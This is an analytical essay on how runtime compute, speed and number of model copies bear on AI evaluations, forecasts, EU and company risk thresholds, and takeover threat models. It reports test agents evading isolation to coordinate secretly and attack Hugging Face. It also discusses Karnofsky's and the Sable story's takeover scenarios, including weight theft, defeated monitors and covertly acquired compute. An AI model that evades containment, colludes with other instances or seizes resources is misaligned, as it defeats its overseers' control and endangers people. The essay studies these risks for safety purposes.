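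On hard tasks, runtime compute can widen the gap between two models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger one was trained with about nine times as much compute. In Ruiloba Portilla's comparison, the larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each extra token, so the gap grew as both models were given more tokens. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more per token.

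A very slow rise can be as limiting as a flat curve. In the earlier example of two models whose curves cross, model A gained about 1.7 percentage points with every tenfold increase in budget. Even if its curve never flattened, it would need about $10²⁴ per task to reach the 80% that model B reached at $1,000 per task.

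## How do forecasters, evaluators and regulators draw the line?

Anyone who writes a forecast, a safety test or a law about AI has to decide which realistic budgets count. Some forecasters include speed and number of copies in their definitions of advanced AI. Auditors and the European Union mostly treat these as resources a model is given, and the EU's main legal threshold leaves them out.

### One genius or a country of them

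Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and restates the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He sums it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Under this definition, the computers that trained the model can run millions of instances of it, and the model takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It can also work alone on a task for days or weeks, and control tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

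A million instances working at ten times human speed would do the work of 10 million people, provided the work can be divided among them. Without the number of instances and their speed, the definition describes one genius working at a normal pace rather than a country of geniuses.

Amodei attributes all these properties to "an AI model", although the number of instances depends on the company's data centre. He says that millions of instances match the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. If a thief copied the weights and ran them on a single server, the model would be just as intelligent, but the thief could not run millions of instances, so the stolen model would no longer meet the literal definition of powerful AI.

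His forecast also depends on the number of copies. He expects powerful AI to fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Part of his argument is about skill, since a tiny number of researchers, often the same ones repeatedly, make the most important discoveries. But he also argues that many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could pursue them at once. Speed helps less, because cells take time to grow and some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so he is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one.

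### Thirty times as many, thirty times as fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025, has a more exact definition. It comes from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder". To have one, the company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. Each agent must complete the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast, on average, as the company's best engineer.

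A company with 1,000 research engineers would therefore need 30,000 agents, which together would do as much coding as 900,000 engineers as good as its best. If its model works fast enough but 5% of its chips can run only 10,000 agents, the model is not a superhuman coder. The same weights would qualify if the company tripled its chips or dismissed two-thirds of its engineers.

Speed in this definition means how quickly an agent finishes a task, not how many tokens it produces per second. Lifland and Jurkovic point out that the agents need not write or think 30 times as fast as a person. An agent could also save time by making fewer mistakes, so the figure of 30 can reflect better weights as well as better hardware.

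Their forecast shows roughly what would be left without the numbers. It starts when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of engineering tasks from AI research, and divides the rest of the way into steps. These are the median estimates for each step, in months of progress at the 2024 rate:

| What the AI still has to master | Lifland | Jurkovic | Two professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
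| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The company's own specialised projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed (30 times as many agents, 30 times as fast) | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they have overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Cost and speed make up 16% to 18% of each column's total. These shares are rough because medians of skewed estimates don't add up exactly, and the estimates are very uncertain. Lifland's 80% range for cost and speed alone is 1 to 48 months.

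Just before that step, the AI can already do the company's real projects as cheaply and quickly as its engineers. So most of the definition remains without the two figures of thirty, but it still includes a budget based on what a human engineer would cost and how long one would take.

The same group, the AI Futures Project, later dropped the figures from its main definition. The milestone in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) is an "Automated Coder", which can do all of a project's coding and replace its entire coding staff. Speed and copies still matter, since replacing 1,000 people takes enough agents, working fast enough, to match their output. The model's definition of superintelligence instead measures how good the system is. The gap between a superintelligence and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.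 This resembles Bostrom's quality form much more than the superhuman coder does.

### Where Apollo's framework puts compute

Sharkey and colleagues, writing for auditors, distinguish a system's absolute capabilities (what it could do given any affordances at all) from its reachable capabilities (what it can do, or get into a position to do, with the affordances it has). In their example, GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers by itself. If it can browse the web, it can find a calculator, so adding the numbers is one of its reachable capabilities.

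The framework has a heading for compute, but there it means training compute. The framework defines "effective compute" as the amount of computation used in training multiplied by how efficiently the training methods use it. According to the framework, more effective compute increases absolute capabilities. Runtime compute has no heading, so we have to infer its place from the framework's examples.

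Most of the examples, including the creation of new instances, point towards affordances. Full control of a supercomputing cluster counts as an excessive affordance for a system still in training, and a program that passes one instance's output to another counts as influencing affordances. Extra hardware and extra copies are therefore things a system is given.

Longer reasoning is harder to classify. Sharkey and colleagues say that prompting a model to reason step by step makes a system more capable of answering questions, and they count such prompts as part of the system. If an operator gets 20,000 more tokens of reasoning out of a model by rewording its standing instructions, then in their terms the system's absolute capabilities have changed. If the operator gets the same 20,000 tokens by raising a token limit, presumably only the affordances have changed, even if the model writes exactly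 the same text.

The ambiguity does little harm in an audit, because the paper recommends more auditing as either absolute capabilities or affordances increase. It matters more to the definition of an absolute capability, because "any affordances at all" includes unlimited hardware, which brings back the problem of the password guesser. The definition excludes the random behaviour of an untrained system, which rules out UNIFORM but not a weak model that somebody retries a billion times.

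### Two lists in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models pose a "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale risk from the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can sign a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, to help show that they comply. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists possible sources of systemic risk and separates capabilities from affordances, much as Apollo does.

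The list of capabilities has 14 entries, including hacking, long-term planning and automating AI research. None mentions speed, number of copies or runtime compute. All three appear in the list headed "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources". Its entries include access to computational power, which a model might use to speed up its operations, and scalability, with rapid inference and parallelisation as examples.

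The list of capabilities does include the ability to self-replicate. Under this division, an AI system that knows how to start 10,000 copies of itself has a capability, but having those copies running is an affordance.

Runtime compute is still subject to the Code when it is classed as an affordance. The chapter covers models rather than whole systems, but signatories accept that they should consider the computing resources available when a model runs. An increase in runtime compute can trigger a new round of lighter tests, and it is one of the Code's examples of a material change that may oblige a company to update its safety report on a model. A company that deliberately makes such a change must finish the update before offering the changed model to customers. That rule applies whether the extra compute has changed a capability or an affordance, because the Code mentions both in the same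 clause.

The difference does matter when a company sets its risk tiers, the levels at which it must add safeguards. Companies must define these tiers in terms of capabilities, and may also use other measures, such as an estimate of the risk. Suppose a company's top tier is a model that can break into a well-defended network unaided, and the company now runs 100 times as many copies of a slightly weaker model. It may have to reassess the risk, but the extra copies alone don't move the model into the top tier.

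Samwald and colleagues describe how much compute the tests need without giving a figure. Companies must make a serious effort to bring out a model's best performance, for example by adjusting its runtime compute. They must at least match the skill and effort of people who might misuse the model, and the conditions in which they expect customers to use it. Test teams need enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and the Code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests.

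The Code does give a budget for outsiders who try to steal a model's weights. It describes them as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. At GPT-6 Astra's standard price of $50 per million output tokens, $1 million would buy 20 billion tokens, 200 times the 100-million-token limit in the simulated network attack that McFadyen and colleagues studied. The comparison is loose, because the €1 million also has to cover people and equipment, but it shows how far a plausible attacker's budget could exceed a generous test budget.

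### Whose budget the companies have in mind

The largest AI companies have their own frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would require stronger safeguards. They revise these documents often, but the versions from early 2025 show several ways of handling budgets:

- Anthropic's thresholds for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons distinguished a model that significantly helps people with a basic technical background from one that substantially helps moderately resourced state programmes.
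- Google DeepMind's threshold for hacking was help that cuts the cost of a serious attack by a factor of ten or more.
- One of Meta's thresholds for hacking was the automated takeover of a well-protected company network, with no stated cost.
- OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement could be met by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months.

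None of these is stated as a number of tokens. Anthropic's wording implies a budget, since a state can buy far more runtime compute than a student can, but the evaluator has to work out how large that budget is. Meta's wording, read literally, would cover a break-in that cost a billion dollars.

OpenAI's threshold refers to the laboratory's own resources and to clock time. If OpenAI doubled its chips and ran twice as many copies of the same model, progress might speed up enough to cross the threshold. Speed and number of copies therefore count towards the danger level under this threshold, although the other thresholds concern what a model enables someone else to do.

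METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, includes cost in the sample wording of its template for company frameworks. Under that wording, a model's hacking ability is unacceptable if it can carry out attacks of the sophistication and scale of a state's, at a cost similar to or lower than that of employing human specialists. If an attack would cost $10 million with human hackers and $50 million with the model, the model is below the line. If the cost of running the model then fell to a fifth, the model would cross the line without any change to its weights. A company that used this wording would therefore have to recheck the cost periodically.

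Even when a threshold specifies no budget, evaluators must choose one to test a model against it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' testing practices with the Code's requirements. It records flexible token limits in hacking tests, and pass@5 scores, which allow five attempts, in some tests concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Five attempts are better than one, but still a small budget compared with the hundreds or thousands used in the studies of repeated sampling.

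### The threshold that counts only training

The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, and so falls under the extra duties, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are all above this threshold. A US rule, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

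Runtime compute doesn't count towards either figure. An operator could spend 10²⁷ operations running a model that took 9 × 10²⁴ to train, and the model would stay below the EU's threshold. A practical reason for excluding it is that a developer can add up its training compute before release, and that total changes only if it trains the model further. It can't do the same for runtime compute, which depends on how much customers use the model later.

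Ord argues that a shift towards runtime compute could undermine rules of this kind, because a model below the threshold might then match one above it. The threshold loses some of its meaning if companies use the extra runtime compute to answer customers, but he thinks the effects are less clear if they use it to produce training material for their next models.

The exchange rates in the previous section imply that models trained with about a tenth of the EU's compute threshold could match models at the threshold on GPQA Diamond by using some 14 times as many tokens. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a result that takes 10²⁶ training operations when a model answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ with enough computation at runtime. He offers this as a possibility, not a measurement, and on hard tasks the smaller model may stop improving before it catches up.

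A better-known example is DeepSeek-R1. In *The Inference Gap* (2026), Caparelli Piochi estimates that its training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold, and notes that it still matched the reported results of OpenAI's o1. This is partly an effect of runtime compute, because R1 writes long chains of reasoning. But its developers also trained it to reason that way, and o1 wrote long chains too. The example shows that training compute is a poor guide to performance, but not how much runtime compute contributed to R1's results.

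The threshold may also soon cover too many models, a problem that calls for the opposite change. In a statement in the *AI Act Documents* on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, drafters of the Code's safety chapter say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these extra duties. They think a threshold of 10²⁵ may have been right when only a handful of models were above it, but may soon stop serving its purpose. Raising it would keep the group small, but would leave more models below it that could catch up with the help of runtime compute.

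The Act still lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. But someone first has to notice what the model can do, and that depends on how much runtime compute they gave it in testing.

### Proposals to cover runtime compute

Caparelli Piochi proposes three additions to the EU's Code. Companies would declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for a single call to the model. They would run their tests for dangerous capabilities with that budget. For high-risk uses, they would also keep complete records of the model's reasoning, which auditors could request.

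The second idea is the strongest because it ties the test to something a company already knows. If customers can set a limit of 500,000 tokens, a test limited to 16,000 is inadequate.

The weakness is that the limit applies only to "a single call", and an agent may call the model hundreds of times during a task, as Caparelli Piochi himself points out. With a limit of 100,000 tokens per call, an agent that makes 500 calls can use 50 million tokens, and 10,000 such agents can use 500 billion. The company would declare the same 100,000 in each case. The declared budget therefore covers the length of one chain of reasoning, but not the total compute, the number of copies or the speed.

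Caparelli Piochi also says that the total runtime compute of agents can far exceed a model's training compute. This is true of all a model's users combined, but it is hardly true of a single task. As a rule of thumb, generating one token takes about the square root of the number of operations used in training, so a model with R1's training compute would have to write nearly 2 trillion tokens to use as much compute as its training did.

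He lists several limits of his proposals. A company can enforce a budget only if customers use the model through its servers. If anyone can download the model's weights, the company can only publish a warning in the documentation. The proposals don't address small models that do well without extra runtime compute because they learned from the answers of large ones. Records of a model's reasoning are useful only if they reflect how it reached its answer, which researchers can't yet guarantee.

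Ansari rates 20 ways of governing runtime use, covering monitoring, verification and enforcement. He finds that at least one major company already runs the basic technology for 15 of them, but concludes that it is ready for use as regulation only where the company running the model cooperates and the users have low to medium technical ability. He rates none of the 20 as adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Anyone who can retrain a model can also remove the safeguards built into its weights, although controls on the platform that runs it may survive. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

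Monitoring runtime use is also more intrusive than monitoring training. A cloud company can ask a few large customers what they are training. Runtime requests arrive in huge numbers, often from other software, and checking them can mean reading what private individuals have written. Local use is even harder to monitor, because when a model runs on someone's own computer, its requests don't pass through a company that could count the tokens.

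### One budget or a range

An evaluator could avoid some of these difficulties by giving every model the same fixed budget. If two models each get a million tokens and the same scaffold, the difference in their scores comes from the models. A laboratory can repeat the test a year later to see whether models have improved, and a small research group can afford to check the result if the budget is small. For the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős, a limit of $300 per problem costs at most about $20,000, while a limit of $3,000 could cost over $200,000. A fixed budget also makes it easier to write a rule that gives a yes or no answer, because each model has a single score instead of a curve of scores at different budgets.

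However, testing two models at a single budget can rank them wrongly for anyone who will use a different budget, and scores on some tests were still rising at the largest budgets tried.

An evaluator can report scores for a range of token budgets for the price of running only the largest. If the evaluator gives a model 10 million tokens and records when it first solves each task, the same run also gives its score at 1 million and at 100,000. This works less well if the model is told its limit and adjusts its pace to fit, because a model given 10 million tokens may begin more slowly than one that has to finish within 100,000.

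The method doesn't extend to all three quantities. Repeated runs give an estimate of what many separate copies would achieve, but a team of copies that communicate has to be tested separately. An evaluator can calculate how long a task would take at a given speed by dividing the number of tokens by the tokens per second and adding any time spent waiting, as long as nothing in the task changes while the model is generating tokens.

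A regulator still has to decide which budget on the curve to worry about. The Code's requirement to match the people who might misuse a model is a sensible way to choose, but the budget would differ for a student, a criminal group and a state. An evaluator could mark all three budgets on the same curve and apply a separate threshold to each. The marks would have to move as prices fall, because a student's $100 will buy more next year. A laboratory that had tested at only one fixed budget would then have to keep an outdated limit or adopt a new one that it can't compare with its old results. If it had published curves, it could raise the largest budget and still compare the earlier points.

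## Can more compute, speed or copies make a tested system dangerous?

A laboratory's curve ends at its largest test, but operators may go well beyond that afterwards. Some AI safety researchers worry that a model could pass every test and later become dangerous without any change to its weights. Their argument has four premises:

1. Safety tests run a model in few instances and with limited budgets.
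2. In use, the model runs in far more instances, sometimes with far larger budgets.
3. Some kinds of harm become possible, or likely, only at the larger scale.
4. Some of that harm would be impossible to undo.

If all four are true, an operator who adds computation, speed or copies could take the model from a range where mistakes are harmless to one where people cannot recover from them.

The premises about the scale of testing and use are well supported. The largest budget that McFadyen and colleagues studied was 100 million tokens per run, and some companies' tests allow only five attempts, while Amodei expects millions of instances of a powerful model to be in use. These premises apply to total use and the heaviest users, but someone who asks a chatbot a medical question uses far fewer tokens than the 10 million allowed in each HealthBench run.

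### One failure in ten million runs

Scale can matter even if the model gains no new ability. Suppose that a model does something seriously harmful in one of every ten million runs, a made-up rate. The expected number of failures is the failure rate times the number of runs:

- 100,000 test runs: 10⁻⁷ × 10⁵ = 0.01 failures
- a billion runs in use: 10⁻⁷ × 10⁹ = 100 failures

If the runs are independent, the evaluators have a 99% chance of seeing no failures, and the model's users are almost certain to see some.

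After *n* runs without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. So 100,000 clean runs rule out only rates above 3 in 100,000, and at that rate a billion runs would include 30,000 failures. To have a 95% chance of catching a failure that happens once in ten million runs, evaluators would need about 30 million runs. Those would cost $15 million at 50 cents each, which a large company could afford, but $9 billion at $300 each, the limit in FrontierMath Erdős.

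The model is no more capable of harm on its billionth run than on its first, but it has had more chances to cause it. The first failure comes after ten million runs on average, 1% of the way to a billion. If somebody notices it and the damage is limited, the company can withdraw the model and avoid most of the other 99 expected failures. The calculation is therefore much more worrying for failures that nobody can repair.

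Extra speed or extra copies also leave less time to react. At a million runs a day, failures are ten days apart on average. At 100 million, there are ten a day. If the company needs a day to notice a failure and shut the model down, it can expect 0.1 further failures in that time at the lower rate and ten at the higher one. Longer runs also add chances of failure. If the risk per token is constant, one run of 42 million tokens is as risky as a thousand runs of 42,000.

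The weakest assumption here is that failures are independent. Copies of a model have the same weaknesses, so an unusual input that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too. If a million people send that input on the same day, a model with a very low average failure rate could fail a million times.

### Tested separately, acting together

Tests of single instances can also miss what instances do as a group. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a hacking test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR, found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.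 The group reached milestones that its members could not have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest.

The test was large, but OpenAI had designed it as many separate tests. An evaluator who had watched one agent at a time, with no others to contact, would have seen none of the cooperation. Nobody could have calculated its effect from the agents' individual scores either, although those scores are enough to calculate the combined success rate of copies that attempt a problem independently. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents under test won't act as a group.

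The incident is strong evidence that the number of instances can change what a system does. However, the agents came from several models, so it isn't a pure case of copying. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. The attack was serious, but it left people able to respond.

Evidence shows that tests with small runtime compute budgets can badly understate a model's abilities. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which could exploit only 5% of the software flaws in one set of tests. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. Most of the improvement came from the scaffold, but the last 29 percentage points came from the extra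 attempts. They conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities, but never an upper bound.

Their conclusion may be too strong for practical purposes. If a model's curve is flat up to a budget of $1 million and a criminal group has $10,000, the evaluators have good evidence about what that group could do with the model. Barnett and Thiergart accept something like this for misuse, where evaluators only need to be better than the attackers at finding what the model can do. They think this reasoning fails for a system that acts on its own, because the system might be better at using its abilities than any human tester is at bringing them out.

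### A population of ordinary workers

None of this evidence is about civilisation-scale harm. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that copies could cause such harm. He asks whether AI systems would win if they attacked humanity, and leaves aside whether they would want to. He assumes each copy is only about as capable as a person working remotely from a computer.

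His estimate of their number starts from a training run of 10³⁰ operations. If each copy then needs 10¹⁴ operations per second, the computation used for training could run the model for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years,

or 300 million copies for one year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and do research on running more copies per chip, which Karnofsky thinks could quickly raise their number to billions.

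Testing one copy would not reveal this. Testers would see something like a skilled employee, and no single employee can overpower a country. If Karnofsky is right, the danger comes from the number of copies, and the weights are the same however many there are.

Karnofsky's number is probably too high for models built like today's. By the earlier rule of thumb, the number of operations needed to produce a token is about the square root of the number used in training, or 10¹⁵ for this model. At a human pace of 200 words per minute, each copy would need about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the computation used in training could run only about 7 million copies for a year. Developers could increase that number by training a smaller model for longer. Amodei's forecast, which amounts to tens or hundreds of millions of people, is closer to Karnofsky's number than to 7 million.

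In *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer who claims no special expertise questions whether anyone would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers who arrived within about a year, or would have much use for them outside certain industries. The writer still finds Karnofsky's conclusion plausible, and does not think it depends on such large numbers.

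It depends much more on coordination, which Karnofsky assumes from the start. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of instances organised themselves without permission, but they did so for only a few days and shared a narrow aim. A secret campaign against humanity would take far longer and would fail if enough copies refused to join or reported the others.

### Sixteen hours on 200,000 chips

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a story in which the danger appears during one very large run. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic finishes training a new model, Sable, and then tests it by running it on 200,000 chips for 16 hours. Sable's task is to solve hard maths problems, including the Riemann hypothesis.

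AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a companion to a video version of the story, quotes the book's figures for Sable, an AI that thinks in vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of words. Each chip produces 100 vectors a second, for a total of over a trillion. If each vector were worth one English word, a person thinking at 200 words per minute for 16 hours a day would need 14,000 years to think a trillion words. During the run, Sable develops new ways of thinking, in something like a different language, and a safeguard that had worked on earlier models then fails to raise the alarm. Sable later steals its own weights and eventually takes over the world.

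Sable uses a plausible amount of computation. It produces 20 million vectors a second, while the cluster in our earlier example could produce 29 million tokens a second. Sable is unusual because it has a "parallel scaling law", by which it thinks better the more machines it runs on, because they share memories and whatever they learn. If Galvanic had run 200,000 separate copies instead, each would have produced only 5.8 million vectors in total. McFadyen and colleagues gave single runs between 5 and 30 million tokens in their main experiment, and nothing like Sable's transformation happened.

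The video version drops this feature. Its Sable runs as many separate copies and reasons in ordinary tokens, and AI in Context says that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a dangerous scenario. But this Sable also retrains its own weights, so the video does not show how a model could become dangerous through scale alone.

One objection is that more compute, speed or copies may never produce a better mind. Vinge's dog gains no human insight from a thousand years of thinking, and older models soon stopped improving on FrontierMath, however many tokens they had left. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for *Asterisk*, makes a related objection, which appears in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. She says that Sable "quite literally wakes up overnight" with a completely new ability and desire to escape, so the story depends on a sudden jump that Yudkowsky and Soares believe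 they can do without. On the book's website, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* defends the pace of a later part of the story. Yudkowsky and Soares say there that they deliberately chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario, and that they could have had Galvanic simply tell Sable to improve itself.

Their defence doesn't provide evidence that a long run can transform a model in this way. The reply about dogs therefore works well against Sable, since we have seen many curves flatten but have never seen a long run suddenly turn a mathematics program into a strategist. The reply is much weaker against Karnofsky's argument, which only requires each copy to be as good as a skilled person from the start.

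### When is there no second chance?

Joe Carlsmith examines the premise about irreversible harm in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024). People often say we have to make advanced AI safe on the "first critical try". Carlsmith ties this phrase to the first time AI systems have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning roughly that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. From then on, safety depends on what the systems choose to do, because it can no longer rest on their being unable to do such harm.

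He distinguishes several ways in which AI systems could have this advantage:

| Who could disempower humanity | Prospects for preventing it, according to Carlsmith |
|---|---|
| One agent acting alone | Possible if the rest of the world stays strong enough; we should aim for this |
| Several agents that coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AI agents to guard against others |
| Several agents that seek power within a short time, without coordinating | Harder still, because cutting off their communication isn't enough |
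| Several agents that seek power over a long time, without coordinating | Easier than over a short time, because people can correct each case before the next |

Copying could put the same model in any of these rows. Carlsmith loosely counts instances as one agent if they have a common origin and work towards the same outcome in the world. Copies of a model that all want a certain company to succeed would be one agent, but copies that each care about their own survival would not. If the copies share a goal, every copy that an operator starts makes a single agent more powerful. Even if each cares about its own survival, copies with the same weights might all react the same way to a war or a natural disaster.

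Speed matters most in the last two rows. If one agent escapes in January and another in July, people have six months to deal with the first. Agents that do everything ten times as fast could leave people less than three weeks, unless the responders also have fast AI systems.

Carlsmith points out that a critical try need not be frightening. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the water could be poisoned and the drinker would not learn from the mistake, but we have good reason to think the water isn't poisoned. People also sometimes succeed the first time at something complicated, such as landing on the Moon, by practising in similar enough but less dangerous conditions.

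Whether developers can rely on small-scale tests depends on how similar those tests are to large-scale use. Yudkowsky and Soares think they are too different. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes their argument that an AI that is safe to test is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They compare relying on the tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth. Kraus replies that they never make clear why there should be so sharp a difference. If abilities grow gradually, developers can use what they learn at each stage to prepare for the next.

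Kraus also notes that intelligence is not the same as power, and that Sable succeeds partly because the people around it are careless. In the story, Galvanic does no real safety testing, and nobody suspects that an AI might have started the pandemic. Better security would make each of Sable's steps harder.

The premise about irreversible harm is therefore the least well supported of the four, since nobody has observed a case or could learn from one if it happened. But Carlsmith adds that critical tries can come well before any AI could take over the world. If a company relies on the claim that its model *can't* do something disastrous, using the model is a critical try with respect to that claim. A company that tested one instance with 10 million tokens and then runs 100,000 instances with a billion tokens each is relying on an untested claim.

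### Withholding the compute

Speed, copies and runtime compute are easier to control than abilities stored in the weights, because an operator can take them away. A company that sees 10,000 copies behaving badly can switch off all but one within minutes. It can also meter each customer's use and raise the limits gradually, running new tests at each step. This is easier than testing a new model, because the weights stay the same and every earlier result still applies at the scale where it was tested.

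Testing in smaller steps makes warning signs easier to catch. Suppose that warning signs appear at 200,000 copies and danger at 300,000. A company that goes from 100,000 copies straight to a million misses the warning. One that starts with 100 copies and doubles the number each time will test 204,800 copies, see the warning and stop. In practice, the company doesn't know beforehand how many copies would be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list the assumptions behind plans of this kind for new models, and most also apply to adding copies. Warning signs must appear before the danger, the gap between the two must be wide enough for tests to detect the signs in time, and evaluators must bring out what the system can do. They argue that developers should have to state and justify such assumptions, and that at present nobody can rigorously justify the one about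 the gap.

Copies pose a further difficulty because the test itself can do harm. The only way to see directly how 200,000 communicating copies behave is to run 200,000 copies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in a test.

Rationing also works only while the company controls the weights, so it fails for models that anyone can download. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believe that determined states could already steal the weights of leading models. A state could then run those models on its own large cluster, and as prices fall, smaller groups can afford to run models at a larger scale.

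Outsiders can steal computation without stealing the weights. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers took one of its access keys for running publicly available models. A stolen key lets the thief run a model at the owner's expense. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. In this kind of theft, the weights stay on the AI company's servers, and the company can cancel the key.

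Finally, an AI system might obtain computing power for itself. Karnofsky concedes that being able to unplug servers would make a takeover harder, but he doesn't find it very reassuring. AI systems could persuade or pay people to rent servers for them, or appear to work for a company while using its machines for something else. Keeping the number of copies low might not help either, because the unused chips would still exist. He quotes Carl Shulman, who describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", where one escaped system could start copying itself.

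How easily it could do this depends on the scale. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at full efficiency it could run ten of Karnofsky's copies. At $2 per chip per hour, a thousand copies would cost $200 an hour, and the system running them would look like an ordinary small customer. A million copies would need 100,000 chips and cost $200,000 an hour, and few customers buy that much. To reach that scale, a system would first have to earn or steal a great deal of money without attracting attention.

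The July agents obtained a way to communicate that OpenAI had not meant to give them, so a system may have more than its operator intended. Getting 100,000 chips is much harder. Cloud companies can see who rents that many chips, so they may be able to withhold compute at the largest scales even after a developer has lost control of the weights. They could do much less about a thousand copies, and whether that many would be dangerous depends on how good the model is.
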